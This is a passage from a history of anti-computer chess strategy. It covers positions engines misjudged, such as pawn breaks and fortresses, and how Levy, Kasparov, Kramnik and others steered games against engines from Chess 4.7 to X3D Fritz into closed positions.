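Cray Blitz had the best total of the 21. The 1981 test gave partial credit, which is why Belle's score includes a fraction and may be slightly too high. Even allowing for that, Deep Thought was much stronger than Belle but found no more of the breaks. This suggests that the programs mainly lacked knowledge about pawns. Marsland drew much the same conclusion from the three easiest breaks, which he thought any program with the right knowledge could find.

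The three hardest test positions all involved giving up a pawn for a positional advantage. In one, Black should push a pawn to f6, but 18 of the 21 programs moved a bishop to f5. Only Awit, which searched selectively at every level, found the pawn move, and Marsland warned that the few successes on these positions may have been luck. ChessBase's obituary, *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62*, lists the six test positions that were hardest for computers, and the correct move in all six is a pawn break.

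The test is small, and programmers who knew the positions could tune their programs to them. It also doesn't show whether a program missed a break because its payoff lay beyond the search depth or because the evaluation undervalued it. But the gap between the two halves is large and fits what strong players found in games.

### Positions that nobody can win

An engine may also calculate correctly that one side has more material but fail to detect that this side can never win. Chess players call a position a fortress when the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break down.

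Hartston (1996), in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, described a position in which Black's two rooks and bishop are shut in behind a wall of locked pawns. White's pawn on b4 can take the rook on a5. If White leaves the rook alone and just moves the king, Black can never get through. Most programs took the rook, which lets Black's own pawn advance to b4, opening the position and winning the game for Black.

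In 2012 the forum user biscuit1953 posted a position with the same idea, in *Blocked Position (No computer common sense)*. Each side has a king and eight pawns, and Black also has two rooks and a bishop. On Shannon's values White is 13 points behind and can reduce this to 8 by taking a rook. That capture is therefore the best move by material count, but it is the only move that loses. Two engines, Slow Chess Blitz and Nagaskaki, took the rook and lost.

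A sufficiently deep search can avoid this mistake without recognising the draw. Louis Zulli reported in the same discussion that Crafty moved its king instead, although it scored White at about −15, because its search found that taking the rook was even worse. He argued that a decent search therefore needed no special code. Hyatt replied that the position might come up at the end of the search, with no depth left to find Black's breakthrough. Quiescence search would then take the rook and score the capture as a gain, and the engine might steer towards the position because of that false score.

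Wrong scores often do no harm to the defending side once the fortress is on the board. Datta discusses in *CHESS#1244* a locked position by the physicist Roger Penrose in which Black is far ahead in material but cannot win. Engines score White as lost, yet easily find the drawing moves. Wrong scores do more harm when an engine has to choose which positions to enter, or when it is ahead and gives something up to avoid a draw, as Rybka did against Hikaru Nakamura in 2008.

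Guid and Bratko show how an engine can turn a win into a draw by entering a fortress. In one of their positions White can take Black's queen with a knight, and every leading program did so. Black then locks the remaining pawns and draws with a bishop against a queen. At search depths from 2 to 20 plies, Rybka scored the locked position at between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favour. White wins by leaving the queen alone and manoeuvring the king and knight to win a pawn on a5, which takes about eight White moves, or 15 plies. An engine that searched deep enough to find this plan would still take the queen, because it scores the drawn position at nearly seven pawns and the plan wins only one.

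Guid and Bratko also ran Rybka and another top engine, Houdini, on twelve positions that an endgame manual by the grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky identifies as fortresses. In all twelve, the scores stopped changing much beyond a certain depth. Scores in a winning position normally keep rising as the search gets deeper, so Guid and Bratko proposed treating a flat score as a warning sign of a fortress. A flat score doesn't prove that a position is a fortress, though. In another position they give, the leading moves also have flat scores, but White can win by sacrificing two pawns. Because the test used only twelve fortresses, it doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

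An ordinary search can confirm a fortress with certainty only through the fifty-move rule, a point the Chessprogramming wiki's *Blockage Detection* page makes about blocked pawn endings. Fifty moves by each side are 100 plies, so right after a pawn move or capture, the draw was far deeper than engines of the period could search.

A program can instead recognise the pattern directly. Berliner had already noted that "a pawn ahead" was not enough to judge his king-march position. If White had an extra pawn on b4 and Black had one on b5, the b5 pawn would guard a4, the king could not get through via a3, and the game would be a draw. Tabibi, Felner and Netanyahu (2004) developed a method for pawn endings that checks whether the pawns keep the king out of the opponent's territory and then whether the blockage is permanent. The method added almost nothing to the running time.

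Positions with more pieces are harder for engines. Hartston's example stays a draw if a White bishop replaces the pawn on b4, provided the bishop, like the pawn, doesn't take the rook. A person who has understood the first version sees this quickly, but according to Hartston, even programs with special rules for fully blocked pawns failed after the change. Albillo, who compiled test positions in which a huge material advantage can never win, thought there were too many kinds to program individually or even cover with useful general rules.

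Programmers also had little incentive to try. An earlier version of Crafty included code that immediately recognised positions like biscuit1953's. Hyatt explained that it slowed the evaluation and slightly reduced the search depth, which lowered the engine's rating, and that the positions were too rare for the code to make up the loss. Richard Vida, whose engine Critter did recognise many of them, agreed that this reduced speed and strength, although Critter was still among the top engines. Leaving out such code made sense against opponents who reached these positions by accident, but less sense against a human who was trying to reach them.

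### Do fewer legal moves allow a deeper search?

Locked pawns also reduce the number of legal moves, which should let an engine search deeper where it needs to. Knuth and Moore's formula gives a rough estimate of the extra depth. The table shows the greatest depth an engine can reach with fewer legal moves, using the same work as a 12-ply search with 35 legal moves in each position.

| Legal moves in each position | Search depth |
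|---|---|
| 35 | 12 plies |
| 20 | 14 plies |
| 10 | 18 plies |
| 5 | 26 plies |

Cutting the number of legal moves from 35 to 20 deepens the search by only two plies, or one more move by each side. Even with ten legal moves, the 19-ply plan from the earlier example is still slightly too long for the search to reach. Closed middlegames usually keep most of the pieces on the board, so their number of legal moves is probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Their plans also tend to be longer, since pieces have to go around the pawns.

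The benefit is much greater in locked endings. In biscuit1953's position White has seven legal moves, and Critter reached 28 plies in about eight seconds after examining 24 million positions. With seven legal moves at every turn, the formula would give more than a trillion positions. Critter needed far fewer, partly because the same few positions kept recurring and it could look up their scores. Later engines could probably find plans like Berliner's king march, which occurs in an ending with few pieces, by searching deeper.

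However, an engine does not search every move to the depth it reports. In the position that White wins by sacrificing two pawns, Guid and Bratko found that Rybka did not recommend the first pawn push, from g3 to g4, even at 30 plies. When they made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, g4 scored highest at 17 plies. Full alpha-beta search would not produce this difference, so Rybka's normal search probably discarded the sacrifice or examined it less deeply. Calculating exact scores for every move took much longer, often too long for a tournament game.

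According to the blog of the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero (2018), conventional engines had by then become very good at positional play because they combined searches of more than 25 plies with countless evaluation rules. The blog calls fortresses the older engines' worst weakness.

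## What did players do to exploit these weaknesses?

David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster) and former Scottish champion, was the first player to develop a method for exploiting these weaknesses. After his best-known match, Levy (1978) wrote that his strategy "involves doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". He made solid moves, kept the two sides' pieces apart, and waited for the program to damage its own position.

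In 1968 David Levy beat the computer scientist John McCarthy in a friendly game, and McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that none would, when he was earning £895 a year. As he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), other researchers joined McCarthy's side, bringing the total to £1,250.

In the same interview, Levy describes his style against people as sharp and risky. He created complicated positions, and opponents who disliked uncertainty played badly or were happy to draw. He had to give this up against a program, because complications put no psychological pressure on it and calculating them is its greatest strength.

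### Levy's matches

In August 1978 Levy played a six-game match against Chess 4.7, Northwestern University's program and the strongest of its day. In the first game he underestimated a sacrifice and reached an ending three pawns down, but the program failed to win it. He won the second and third games with his do-nothing strategy, and then needed only half a point from the remaining three to win his bet. In the fourth he experimented by trying to out-calculate the program in forced lines, and lost. He returned to his earlier strategy in the fifth and won the match 3½–1½.

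The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the moves of the fifth game, in which Levy played White. It began 1.c4 Nf6 2.a3 c6 3.d3 d5. The program soon took the pawn on c4, and Levy recaptured with his queen and moved it back to c2. He put a bishop on g2, castled, and moved his queen to b1 on move 12. All his pieces and pawns were then on his first three ranks.

The program had already moved its queen to b6 and then to c5. Levy attacked it there with his b-pawn, then on b5 with his a-pawn, then on a5 by moving a bishop to c3. By move 20 the queen had moved seven times in eleven moves and stood on a7, at the edge of the board. Chess 4.7 then attacked with a knight and its f-pawn, but only exchanged knights and ended up with an isolated pawn on e5.

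Levy answered by moving his bishop from c3 via e1 to e3, where it pinned a knight to the queen on a7. He won a pawn on move 34, the 17th ply after the bishop left c3, and the program resigned nine moves later, a bishop down. The program had alternatives along the way, so Levy couldn't have calculated the whole sequence, but he only needed to know that his pieces were improving while the program's were not.

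Levy won all three games in which he says he used the strategy and scored half a point in the other two. His total of 3½ was still low for his rating of 2320. Creative Computing (1984) put the program's strength at around 1850, while its predecessor, Chess 4.6, was rated 2040 earlier in 1978. Against an opponent in that range, the Elo formula gives Levy between 4.2 and 4.7 points from five games. Five games are too few to measure the strategy's effect, particularly as Levy dropped points in one of them through a deliberate experiment.

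Levy extended the bet for another five years, and in 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion, 4–0. Cray Blitz lost two of the games because of hardware failures, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one of the program's three authors worked. Hyatt, another author, later said he didn't think it could have won the match even without the failures.

By then Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher who had bet against Levy, was advocating the strategy. *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) quotes his argument that in a blocked position without tactics, the machine sooner or later drifts into a strategically lost position that it can't recognise as lost. Michie thought the main risk was that a player stronger than Levy but less used to computers may be tempted to try some tactics before this happens, and get lost in the calculations.

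Michie's evidence included a 30-minute game that Dominic Lawson, a former county player of about 2250 strength, played against Deep Thought after an hour or so of instruction from Levy. Lawson got the machine into serious trouble, by Michie's account, but ran short of time and lost. About a month earlier, Deep Thought had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Michie was arranging a match between Levy and Deep Thought at the time, so he had some reason to make it sound close.

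Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* notes that Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years, and that the machine's team had added 30 evaluation terms before the match. Levy also didn't follow his own advice. In the third game he gave up a bishop for two pawns and an attack within eleven moves, and lost in 22.

The second game was a better test of the strategy. Deep Thought's operator thought that Levy had found the right approach (Jansen 1989, in *Levy*). The machine kept scoring itself about a pawn ahead for positional reasons, while Levy gradually got back to near equality. Then he overlooked something on move 36 and lost six moves later. The strategy could still produce playable positions against the strongest machine in the world, but Levy had to avoid tactical mistakes for the whole game, and he no longer could.

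### Leaving the opening book early

Once an engine left its opening book, it had to rely on its search and evaluation at a stage when few pieces were in contact and most plans took many moves to carry out. Levy probably played 2.a3, a harmless move that few players choose, to take the engine out of its book.

Bengtson annotated five of his fast online games against engines from 1997 and 1998. In one, playing White, he pushed a pawn to h3 on move 8. He admitted that it wasn't the most flexible move, but he expected it to take the engine out of its opening book. The engine's next two moves were a doubtful bishop move and a pawn push to e5 that already left White better. Keene writes in *Deep end* that Kasparov noticed a similar fault when he studied Deep Thought's games before playing it in 1989: the machine played poorly in openings outside its regular repertoire.

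The player also gives up known good moves by doing this. A slow pawn move does little harm in a closed position, but it can be serious if the position opens. Kasparov's unusual openings against Deep Blue in 1997 also took him away from his own strengths. Programmers learned to prepare their opening books against the method, too. Bengtson wrote that the best programs' books now avoided positions like his, so reaching one took luck or extreme ingenuity.

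### Locking the centre

Leaving the opening book helped only if the resulting position suited the human. In a game against GNU Chess, a free engine, Bengtson played Black and advanced pawns to e5 and c5 on moves 6 and 7. White's pawns on c4, d5 and e4 then faced Black's on c5, d6 and e5, and none of the six could move forward.

Bengtson calls the push to c5 a horrible line because it gives White extra space and Black nothing in return. He would have regretted it against a strong human, but he was glad to have a blocked position against an engine. A typical evaluation function rewards the extra space, so it would not lead the engine to avoid such a position.

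A Dutch amateur named Engelkes published a more extreme setup, which he called the "super-hedgehog", in the magazine *New in Chess*. White puts pawns on a3, b3, d3, e3, g3 and h3, knights on d2 and e2, and bishops on b2 and g2. White then moves pieces back and forth along the back rank until the engine pushes a centre pawn to gain space. White pushes the neighbouring pawn past it, which locks the centre and leaves White well placed to advance on that side of the board.

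Bengtson thought that by 1998 the top programs were too strong for a strategy of doing nothing. His own attempt against Crafty was the long draw in which the engine shuffled its queen and rooks for 49 moves, and he was lucky to get it. On move 106 Crafty gave a pointless check when it could have advanced a pawn to g5. Bengtson couldn't believe that Black would have survived the pawn move. Doing nothing gives the engine time to build up an attack, and it may find the right plan by chance even if it can't look for one.

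Players who left the centre open took a greater risk. Keene describes a 1988 game in which Ildikó Madl, a member of Hungary's gold-medal women's team, lost in 33 moves to the Novag Super Expert, a commercial chess computer. She chose the Sicilian Defence, which leads to open tactical fights, and Keene thought the quieter Caro-Kann would have been wiser. On move 19 she threatened mate with a bishop. Keene remarks that this might have unnerved a human, but the computer found a combination that won a pawn and exposed her king.

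### Preparing an attack behind locked pawns

Locking the centre prevents quick losses, but the player still needs a way to win. The usual plan was to advance the pawns on the side where the engine's king stood. With the centre locked, the engine can't easily counterattack there, and the pawn attack does no visible damage until it is well advanced.

In the game in which Bengtson played h3, he pushed his f-pawn to f4 on move 10, then brought up his g-pawn and h-pawn. Meanwhile, the engine moved its king from g8 to h7 and back. It lost its first piece on move 21 and was mated on move 28. From the first push of the f-pawn to the loss of the piece is 23 plies, far more than an engine on a home computer could search in a fast game. Bengtson could be confident in the attack without calculating it because he knew this type of position.

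The Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel did the same at a higher level. He specialized in the AEGON tournaments in The Hague, where every game was between a human and a computer. In 1991 he won all six of his games there (Chessprogramming wiki, *Aegon 1991*). Hartston (1995), in *Chess*, gives van der Wiel's game with Black against the engine HIARCS, a win that decided first place in the 1995 event.

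The game began 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.Nc3 Bb4 4.e5 b6. HIARCS, playing White, moved its queen to g4, castled kingside and pushed its h-pawn to h5. Van der Wiel exchanged a pair of bishops and castled queenside.

Van der Wiel got the structure he wanted from a standard opening, the French Defence, without needing a strange first move. White's pawns on d4 and e5 were locked against Black's on d5 and e6. By move 15 Black had moved a bishop to b4 and back to f8, and a knight to a6 and back to b8. Wasting so many moves would probably lose in an open position, but here White had more pieces in play and no open lines for them.

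The game continued 16.b4 Be7 17.Qh3 g5 18.hxg6 fxg6 19.g4 Ng7 20.Bxh6. On move 18 HIARCS captured *en passant*, taking a pawn that had just advanced two squares as if it had moved only one. Its bishop then took the pawn on h6. These two captures removed both h-pawns from the file where HIARCS's own king and queen stood.

HIARCS was a pawn ahead for several moves, while van der Wiel's attack as Black was already under way. He put both rooks on the h-file and had regained the pawn by move 27. HIARCS gave up a rook for a knight on move 34 and resigned a move later.

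A slow attack fails if the defender opens the centre in time. Engines had found some of the pawn breaks in the Bratko-Kopec test, so a player could not count on the engine missing one. Bengtson and van der Wiel reduced this risk by choosing structures in which the engine had few useful breaks.

### Offering a piece to open a file

HIARCS opened the file by taking a pawn. In a trick nicknamed the "Trojan horse", the player offers a piece to open a file. Suppose White has castled kingside, and Black has a knight on g4, a pawn on h5 and a rook on h8. White attacks the knight by pushing a pawn to h3, and Black leaves the knight on g4. If White's pawn takes the knight, Black's h-pawn recaptures, which opens the h-file for the rook to attack towards White's king.

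White has won a knight for a pawn, a gain of two points on Shannon's values. If the evaluation subtracts 0.3 for the missing pawn in front of the king, the capture still appears to gain 1.7. The engine takes the knight unless its search reaches the mate or a large loss of material. This is an example of Berliner's positive horizon effect.

Bengtson's win over GNU Chess ended with a similar idea. On move 22 he put a rook on b3, where White's a-pawn could take it. The engine left the rook alone for three moves and took it on the fourth, which opened the a-file. Black recaptured with a pawn, and two moves after White's capture his other rook gave mate on a1. White had lost a knight earlier, so its position was probably already hopeless. Bengtson also mentions many "stock" wins, such as those that began with a bishop sacrifice for the h7 pawn when the attack that followed was too deep for the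 machine to calculate.

Sometimes the engine captured material that its opponent hadn't deliberately offered. In a 1997 game, Crafty gave up a knight and a bishop for a rook and three pawns. This gains two points on Shannon's values, 8 against 6, but Bengtson thought that Black was obviously winning, and he won after 74 moves. He hadn't expected the capture. He thought a player could plan for a blocked position but not for a greedy capture, although in another game he chose a bishop move hoping to provoke one. Crafty took a pawn and lost, but Bengtson guessed that correct play would have led to a draw.

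A piece sacrifice is the riskiest of these methods. If the engine searches deep enough to find a defence, the player is a piece behind against an opponent that rarely makes tactical mistakes. A player who has only locked the centre can keep waiting. The sacrifice also stops working when engines search a few plies deeper, while a twenty-move plan remains beyond their search depth for much longer.

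### Replaying a won game

Players could also repeat a game they had already won, as Shannon had warned. This required no understanding of the engine's weaknesses, and it carried little risk because the player already knew the line worked.

Small differences could prevent a player from repeating an earlier game against an engine. An engine that stops after a set time instead of at a set depth may search one ply more or less the next time and play a different move. An engine with several book moves to choose from may vary much earlier. Levy opened with 1.c4 Nf6 2.a3 in both the third and fifth games of 1978, but Chess 4.7 moved a knight to c6 the first time and a pawn to c6 the second. In 1989 he twice began 1.d4 f5 2.Bg5, and Deep Thought also gave two different replies.

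Repeating a won game move for move worked best at home, against a commercial machine with a fixed level and a small opening book. Programmers could also have an engine store its earlier games and score a position differently after losing from it. The programmers of Bebe describe a learning mechanism of this general kind in a collection with a preface by Thompson (1990). A player who couldn't repeat a game move for move could still repeat its structure, as Levy did, and hope for the same kind of mistake.

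### Should the player exchange queens?

Advice on exchanging pieces conflicted. One reason to avoid exchanges was that fewer pieces means fewer legal moves, which lets the engine search deeper. But trading queens removes the most dangerous tactical piece, so a human is less likely to lose to a combination.

Exchanging queens leaves fewer legal moves, which helps an engine search deeper, but Knuth and Moore's formula suggests that this effect was small. Suppose the exchange reduces the average number of legal moves from 35 to 25. An engine that could search 12 plies before the exchange still can't complete a 13th with the same amount of work, because the 13-ply search would examine about 6.3 billion end positions and the original search examines 3.7 billion. Exchanging several more pieces would let the engine search significantly deeper, and endings with only a few pieces left could suit it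 very well.

Levy's own games don't settle the question. The table covers the two matches for which the moves survive in these records.

| Opponent and game | Queens exchanged by | Levy's result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.7, game 1 | move 17 | draw |
| Chess 4.7, game 2 | never | win |
| Chess 4.7, game 3 | move 20 | win |
| Chess 4.7, game 4 | move 8 | loss |
| Chess 4.7, game 5 | move 41 | win |
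| Deep Thought, game 1 | never | loss |
| Deep Thought, game 2 | move 23 | loss |
| Deep Thought, game 3 | never | loss |
| Deep Thought, game 4 | never | loss |

He scored 1½ points from the four games with an early exchange and 2 from the other five. The opponents differed so much in strength that even a large gap between the two results would have meant little.

Exchanging queens removed one source of tactics, but it didn't make an open position safe. In the third game of 1978, Levy offered to exchange queens, then doubled his rooks on the b-file and slowly created a passed pawn, which reached c7 on move 38 and decided the game. In the fourth game the queens were exchanged much earlier, but the centre was already opening and the program still out-calculated him. In the second game against Deep Thought, he lost to an attack by a knight and two advanced pawns nineteen moves after the queens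 were exchanged.

Exchanging queens also removed the player's own best attacking piece. Van der Wiel kept his queen throughout the game against HIARCS, and Bengtson's kingside attack ended with a queen giving mate. Levy himself declined an exchange in his fifth game against Chess 4.7 by retreating to b1 on move 12. An exchange made sense for a player who wanted to win slowly with a passed pawn or hold a draw, but much less for one preparing to attack the king. Either way, players had to be more careful about exchanging pawns than queens, because each pawn exchange could open a line for the engine's remaining pieces.

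## How did Kasparov and Kramnik use the strategy in their matches?

Between 1996 and 2003, Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik played a total of five matches against leading engines. Kasparov was world champion until Kramnik took the title from him in 2000. Both men often tried to lock the pawns or exchange queens early. The engines' teams gradually learned to choose openings that made this harder.

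| Match | Human's wins | Draws | Human's losses | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1996 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4–2 |
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2½–3½ |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4–4 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3–3 |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, 2003 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2–2 |

### Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996

Kasparov started the first match, in Philadelphia, by playing as he might have against a person. Playing Black in the first game, he answered 1.e4 c5 2.c3 with 2...d5, which opens the centre. The Independent's chess column called this a good move but the wrong one against a machine, because it led to a wild, open game. Kasparov lost, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions.

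In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) write that after the first game, Kasparov studied the machine's play, found weaknesses in it and used them to score four points from the other five games. C.J. Tan of the IBM team said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that Kasparov had also found out how strong the machine was and had changed his style because of it.

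The fifth game decided the match. Kasparov, again with Black, replied to 1.e4 with 1...e5 instead of the sharper Sicilian. He offered a draw on move 23, when neither side had a clear advantage. IBM's team declined, and Deep Blue lost. In the sixth game he pushed his queenside pawns to a5, b6 and c5, which shut in Deep Blue's bishop on b8 and its rook on a8. The machine made aimless moves while he improved his position, and he won with both pieces still out of play.

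### The 1997 rematch

Kasparov prepared an anti-computer strategy for the rematch in New York. In his Time magazine article *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, he described it as the conventional wisdom of the day, which was to avoid early confrontations, play slowly, provoke positional mistakes, and make no tactical mistakes when the game came to a head. He wrote that this worked perfectly in the first game and never again.

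In that game Kasparov chose a quiet opening, the Réti, which Hartston called an anti-computer special because it kept the two sides' pieces apart. None of his pieces crossed the fourth rank in the entire game. Deep Blue suddenly opened the position, but Kasparov had calculated the complications correctly. He gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, and won with his passed pawns. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the queens came off if it had searched a few plies deeper.

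In the second game Kasparov had Black and chose a passive, closed line of the Ruy Lopez. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, in *A new era*, a book written from Kasparov's side, call his move 5...Be7 an obvious choice given his strategy. But Deep Blue played the closed position very well, restricting his pieces and preparing slowly before opening the a-file. On move 37 it could have won pawns by moving its queen to b6, but it moved a bishop to e4 instead, which left Kasparov without counterplay.

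Kasparov could not believe that a machine had found this move and hinted that a person had helped it. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue's search first rated the queen move highest, then found that Kasparov would get good compensation for the lost pawns, and switched to a move that kept the gains without giving him that compensation. All of these lines were within Deep Blue's search depth. So a move that looked like long-term judgement was largely the result of calculation, and the closed position did not protect Kasparov from it.

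Kasparov resigned shortly afterwards, in a position he could have drawn by perpetual check. The draw lay slightly beyond Deep Blue's search depth. Anti-computer players hope for such gaps, but Kasparov had assumed that the machine would not miss a draw, so he did not look for one himself.

Kasparov began the third game with 1.d3, a first move masters hardly ever play, to get Deep Blue out of its opening book. But after 1...e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.c4, the game had become a kind of English Opening, which he could have reached by ordinary moves. He built a dominating position, then unexpectedly gave up a pawn. He had no serious winning chances after the queens came off, and the game was a draw.

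Kasparov reportedly remarked that he was also playing "anti-Kasparov chess". Schaeffer and Plaat likewise thought he had handicapped himself by avoiding the positions in which he felt most comfortable. His two losses, in the second and sixth games, both came in openings that his old rival Anatoly Karpov liked to play with Black and that Kasparov knew mainly from the White side.

The fourth game shows both the benefit and the drawback of the strategy. Kasparov, playing Black, chose the opening 1.e4 c6 2.d4 d6, which he had never played in a tournament. The English grandmaster John Nunn explains in *Comp Deep Blue* that Kasparov brought his light-squared bishop out first and then built a barrier of pawns on light squares behind it. If the centre became blocked, he would be left with the more useful of his two bishops. His position was cramped, but Deep Blue played without a plan and he gained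 a large advantage. He then ran short of time, exchanged into an ending that looked winning, and missed at least one win in it.

Kasparov was better in the fifth game too. Deep Blue offered a queen exchange that improved his pawn structure, and many grandmasters expected him to win. The machine let his g-pawn advance, attacked his king with its few remaining pieces, and drew by perpetual check.

The match was level before the last game. Kasparov played the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely used, and on move 7 he pushed a pawn to h6. This allowed a well-known knight sacrifice on e6, and he resigned on move 19. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had simply played two moves in the wrong order.

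The strategy earned Kasparov one win in six games, but according to Schaeffer and Plaat he had the advantage in four of them, and they believed he played the better chess overall. His plan was good at producing favourable positions, but these were not easy to win against an opponent that defended accurately for hours, and the plan was little help in the two games he lost. Kasparov judged the strategy more harshly, writing that the match had proved there should be no special anti-computer strategy and that to beat Deep Blue he just had to play great chess.

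### Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2002

In October 2002, Kramnik played eight games in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a version of the commercial engine Fritz that ran on eight processors. Deep Fritz examined about three million positions a second, less than 2% of Deep Blue's rate, but better programming made up for some of the difference.

Kramnik played Black in the first game and used the Berlin Defence, a line of the Ruy Lopez in which the players exchange queens on move 8. In *Deep Fritz (2741)*, the German grandmaster Karsten Mueller (2002) thought it an ideal choice, since White can make progress only with very long plans. Both sides then exchanged their rooks. On move 25 Fritz pushed a pawn to h4, which led to an ending in which neither king could get past the pawns. Mueller doubted that a person would have played this move, because it made the draw obvious. Fritz could have set Black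 more problems by bringing its king up first, although he thought the game would probably still have been a draw.

Kramnik won the second game after Fritz made a strange retreat on move 12, moving its bishop back to its starting square, f8. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002), Fritz calculated that White's best move was to retreat a knight, after which both sides would repeat their moves and draw. Kramnik did not intend to repeat, so the bishop's retreat only lost time.

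On move 27, Fritz gave a bishop check that Kramnik hadn't foreseen, and he had to think for a long time to get through the complications. He came out with the better pawn structure and a more active king and rook. Fritz could only defend, and its operators resigned on move 57.

The third game was a clearer success for the strategy, because Kramnik won it from a worse position. Fritz, with White, came out of the opening with the better position, but the queens had been exchanged and the pawn structure was rigid. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002), Fritz could not find a way to use its advantage. Kramnik spent more than half an hour on his 18th move, knight to b4, which led to exchanges that left White passive. His rooks then took control of the centre, and he won a pawn ending.

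Fritz's team could not change how the engine evaluated positions during the match, but before each game Alexander Kure, who wrote its opening book, was allowed to choose which lines it would play. For the fourth game the team chose a more open line. Kramnik still got an advantage, but the game was drawn and he led 3–1.

In the fifth game the queens stayed on the board to the end, for the first time in the match. Frans Morsch, who wrote Fritz, considered this the main difference from the earlier games. Kramnik exchanged other pieces whenever he could, but he was a pawn down and heading for a long defence with queens and knights. With 15 minutes left for six moves, he moved his queen to c4. ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002) reports that he had rejected this move earlier but forgot what was wrong with it. Fritz won a piece with a knight check, and Kramnik resigned.

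Kramnik lost the fifth game to a three-ply tactic, after several hours of pressure in which any oversight could lose the game. The engine's long-term planning had not improved since the third game.

Kramnik's next loss, in game 6, followed a more deliberate decision. Playing White, he had a clear advantage in a complicated position with most of the pieces still on the board. He thought for 42 minutes on move 17, and two moves later he sacrificed a knight on f7 to draw Black's king into the open. The king reached h6 within four moves.

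ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002) reports that Kramnik planned to give check with his queen on move 27 and then advance his f-pawn, which he thought would win. But Fritz, playing Black, could answer by moving a bishop to h4, the only move that didn't lose immediately, and win. Fritz had found this reply many moves earlier. Kramnik noticed it in time to change his plan, but he had only 15 minutes left and his attack was running out. He resigned on move 34.

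Kramnik said afterwards that he had been unable to resist the beauty of the sacrifice, which might have made this the best game of his life. Mail & Guardian's *Deep Fritz, what a beauty* (2002) quotes him as saying he "did the right thing from a human point of view". He was right, since a person defending Black's position might well have gone wrong, but an engine only had to calculate forced lines. The sacrifice gave Fritz the type of position that Kramnik had kept from it in games 2 and 3. ChessBase's *Did Mig find a draw for Kramnik in game six?* (2002) reports that the chess journalist Mig Greengard later looked for a draw in the final position, and analysis suggests that Fritz probably could not have forced a win.

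Kramnik returned to his original approach in game 7. ChessBase's *News flash* (2002) calls the position typically anti-computer, but he couldn't take advantage of it and ended up defending for a draw. The last game was also drawn. Over the match, he scored three points in the four games where the queens came off early enough to suit him, and one point in the other four. The sample is small, and the blunder in game 5 could have happened in a quieter position, but the results support the advice to exchange queens when seeking a slow game against an engine.

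### Kasparov against Deep Junior, 2003

Kasparov played Deep Junior, the reigning computer world champion, in New York in early 2003. He mostly followed his conclusion from 1997 and played the sharp openings he knew. In the first game he pushed his g-pawn to g4 on move 7, took the initiative and won in 27 moves. In the third game he made a similar advance, this time sacrificing the pawn. Short of time, he took risks, missed a certain draw and lost. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) gives the moves of all six games.

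The fourth game came closest to the anti-computer strategy. Kasparov, with Black, set up a Hedgehog, with a row of pawns in front of his pieces, similar to Engelkes's "super-hedgehog". After long manoeuvring, Deep Junior found active play on the queenside and got the better position, and Kasparov had to search for a way into a drawn rook ending. In this game, at least, a passive formation was no longer enough to make the engine go wrong.

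In the fifth game, Deep Junior sacrificed a bishop on h2 on move 10, which exposed Kasparov's king. Kasparov chose not to test the sacrifice at the board and let the game end in a draw by repetition. In the sixth, he gave up a rook for a knight and gained a pawn and good winning chances, but immediately offered a draw. Deep Junior's team declined, then accepted five moves later.

Most of the grandmasters present thought that Kasparov could have played for a win. ChessBase quotes him as saying that his top priority that day was not to lose, and adds that he feared a repeat of his last game against Deep Blue. The strategy required a player to wait patiently for the machine to make a mistake, and six years after that game Kasparov doubted that he could avoid making one himself.

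### Kasparov against X3D Fritz, 2003

In November of the same year, Kasparov played four games in New York against X3D Fritz, a version of Fritz with a three-dimensional display. He wore special glasses and spoke his moves aloud. He began the first game with 1.Nf3, although by then he nearly always opened with 1.e4 against people (Mueller and Mig, *Kasparov,G*, 2003). He sacrificed a pawn and outplayed Fritz in the opening, but could not turn his advantage into a win, partly because he was running short of time.

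David Levy, writing for ChessBase, blamed Fritz's team for this opening. The team had reportedly chosen the line to prove that Fritz could handle it better than Deep Junior had. Levy thought a team should let its program play only lines that suited the program's style.

In the second game, Kasparov played Kramnik's Berlin Defence. Fritz's team had prepared 4.d3, a quieter move that kept the queens on the board. On move 10, Fritz pushed a pawn to d5 and closed the centre, and the commentators thought Kasparov had got what he wanted. But Fritz's play surprised them again. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* (2003) reports that Fritz kept finding the moves the watching grandmasters suggested, and built up play on the queenside while Kasparov prepared an attack on the kingside.

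The closed centre had so far given Kasparov no more than a playable position. With about twelve minutes left for eight moves, he put a rook on g7, overlooking that this left his other rook undefended. Fritz captured a pawn on e5 with a rook. If Kasparov recaptured, Fritz's queen could take the rook on f8. He played on for a few moves and resigned.

### The third game

Kasparov was a point behind with two games left. Three days later, playing White, he won the game that best shows what the strategy could do. It began 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 d5 4.d4 c6 5.e3 a6.

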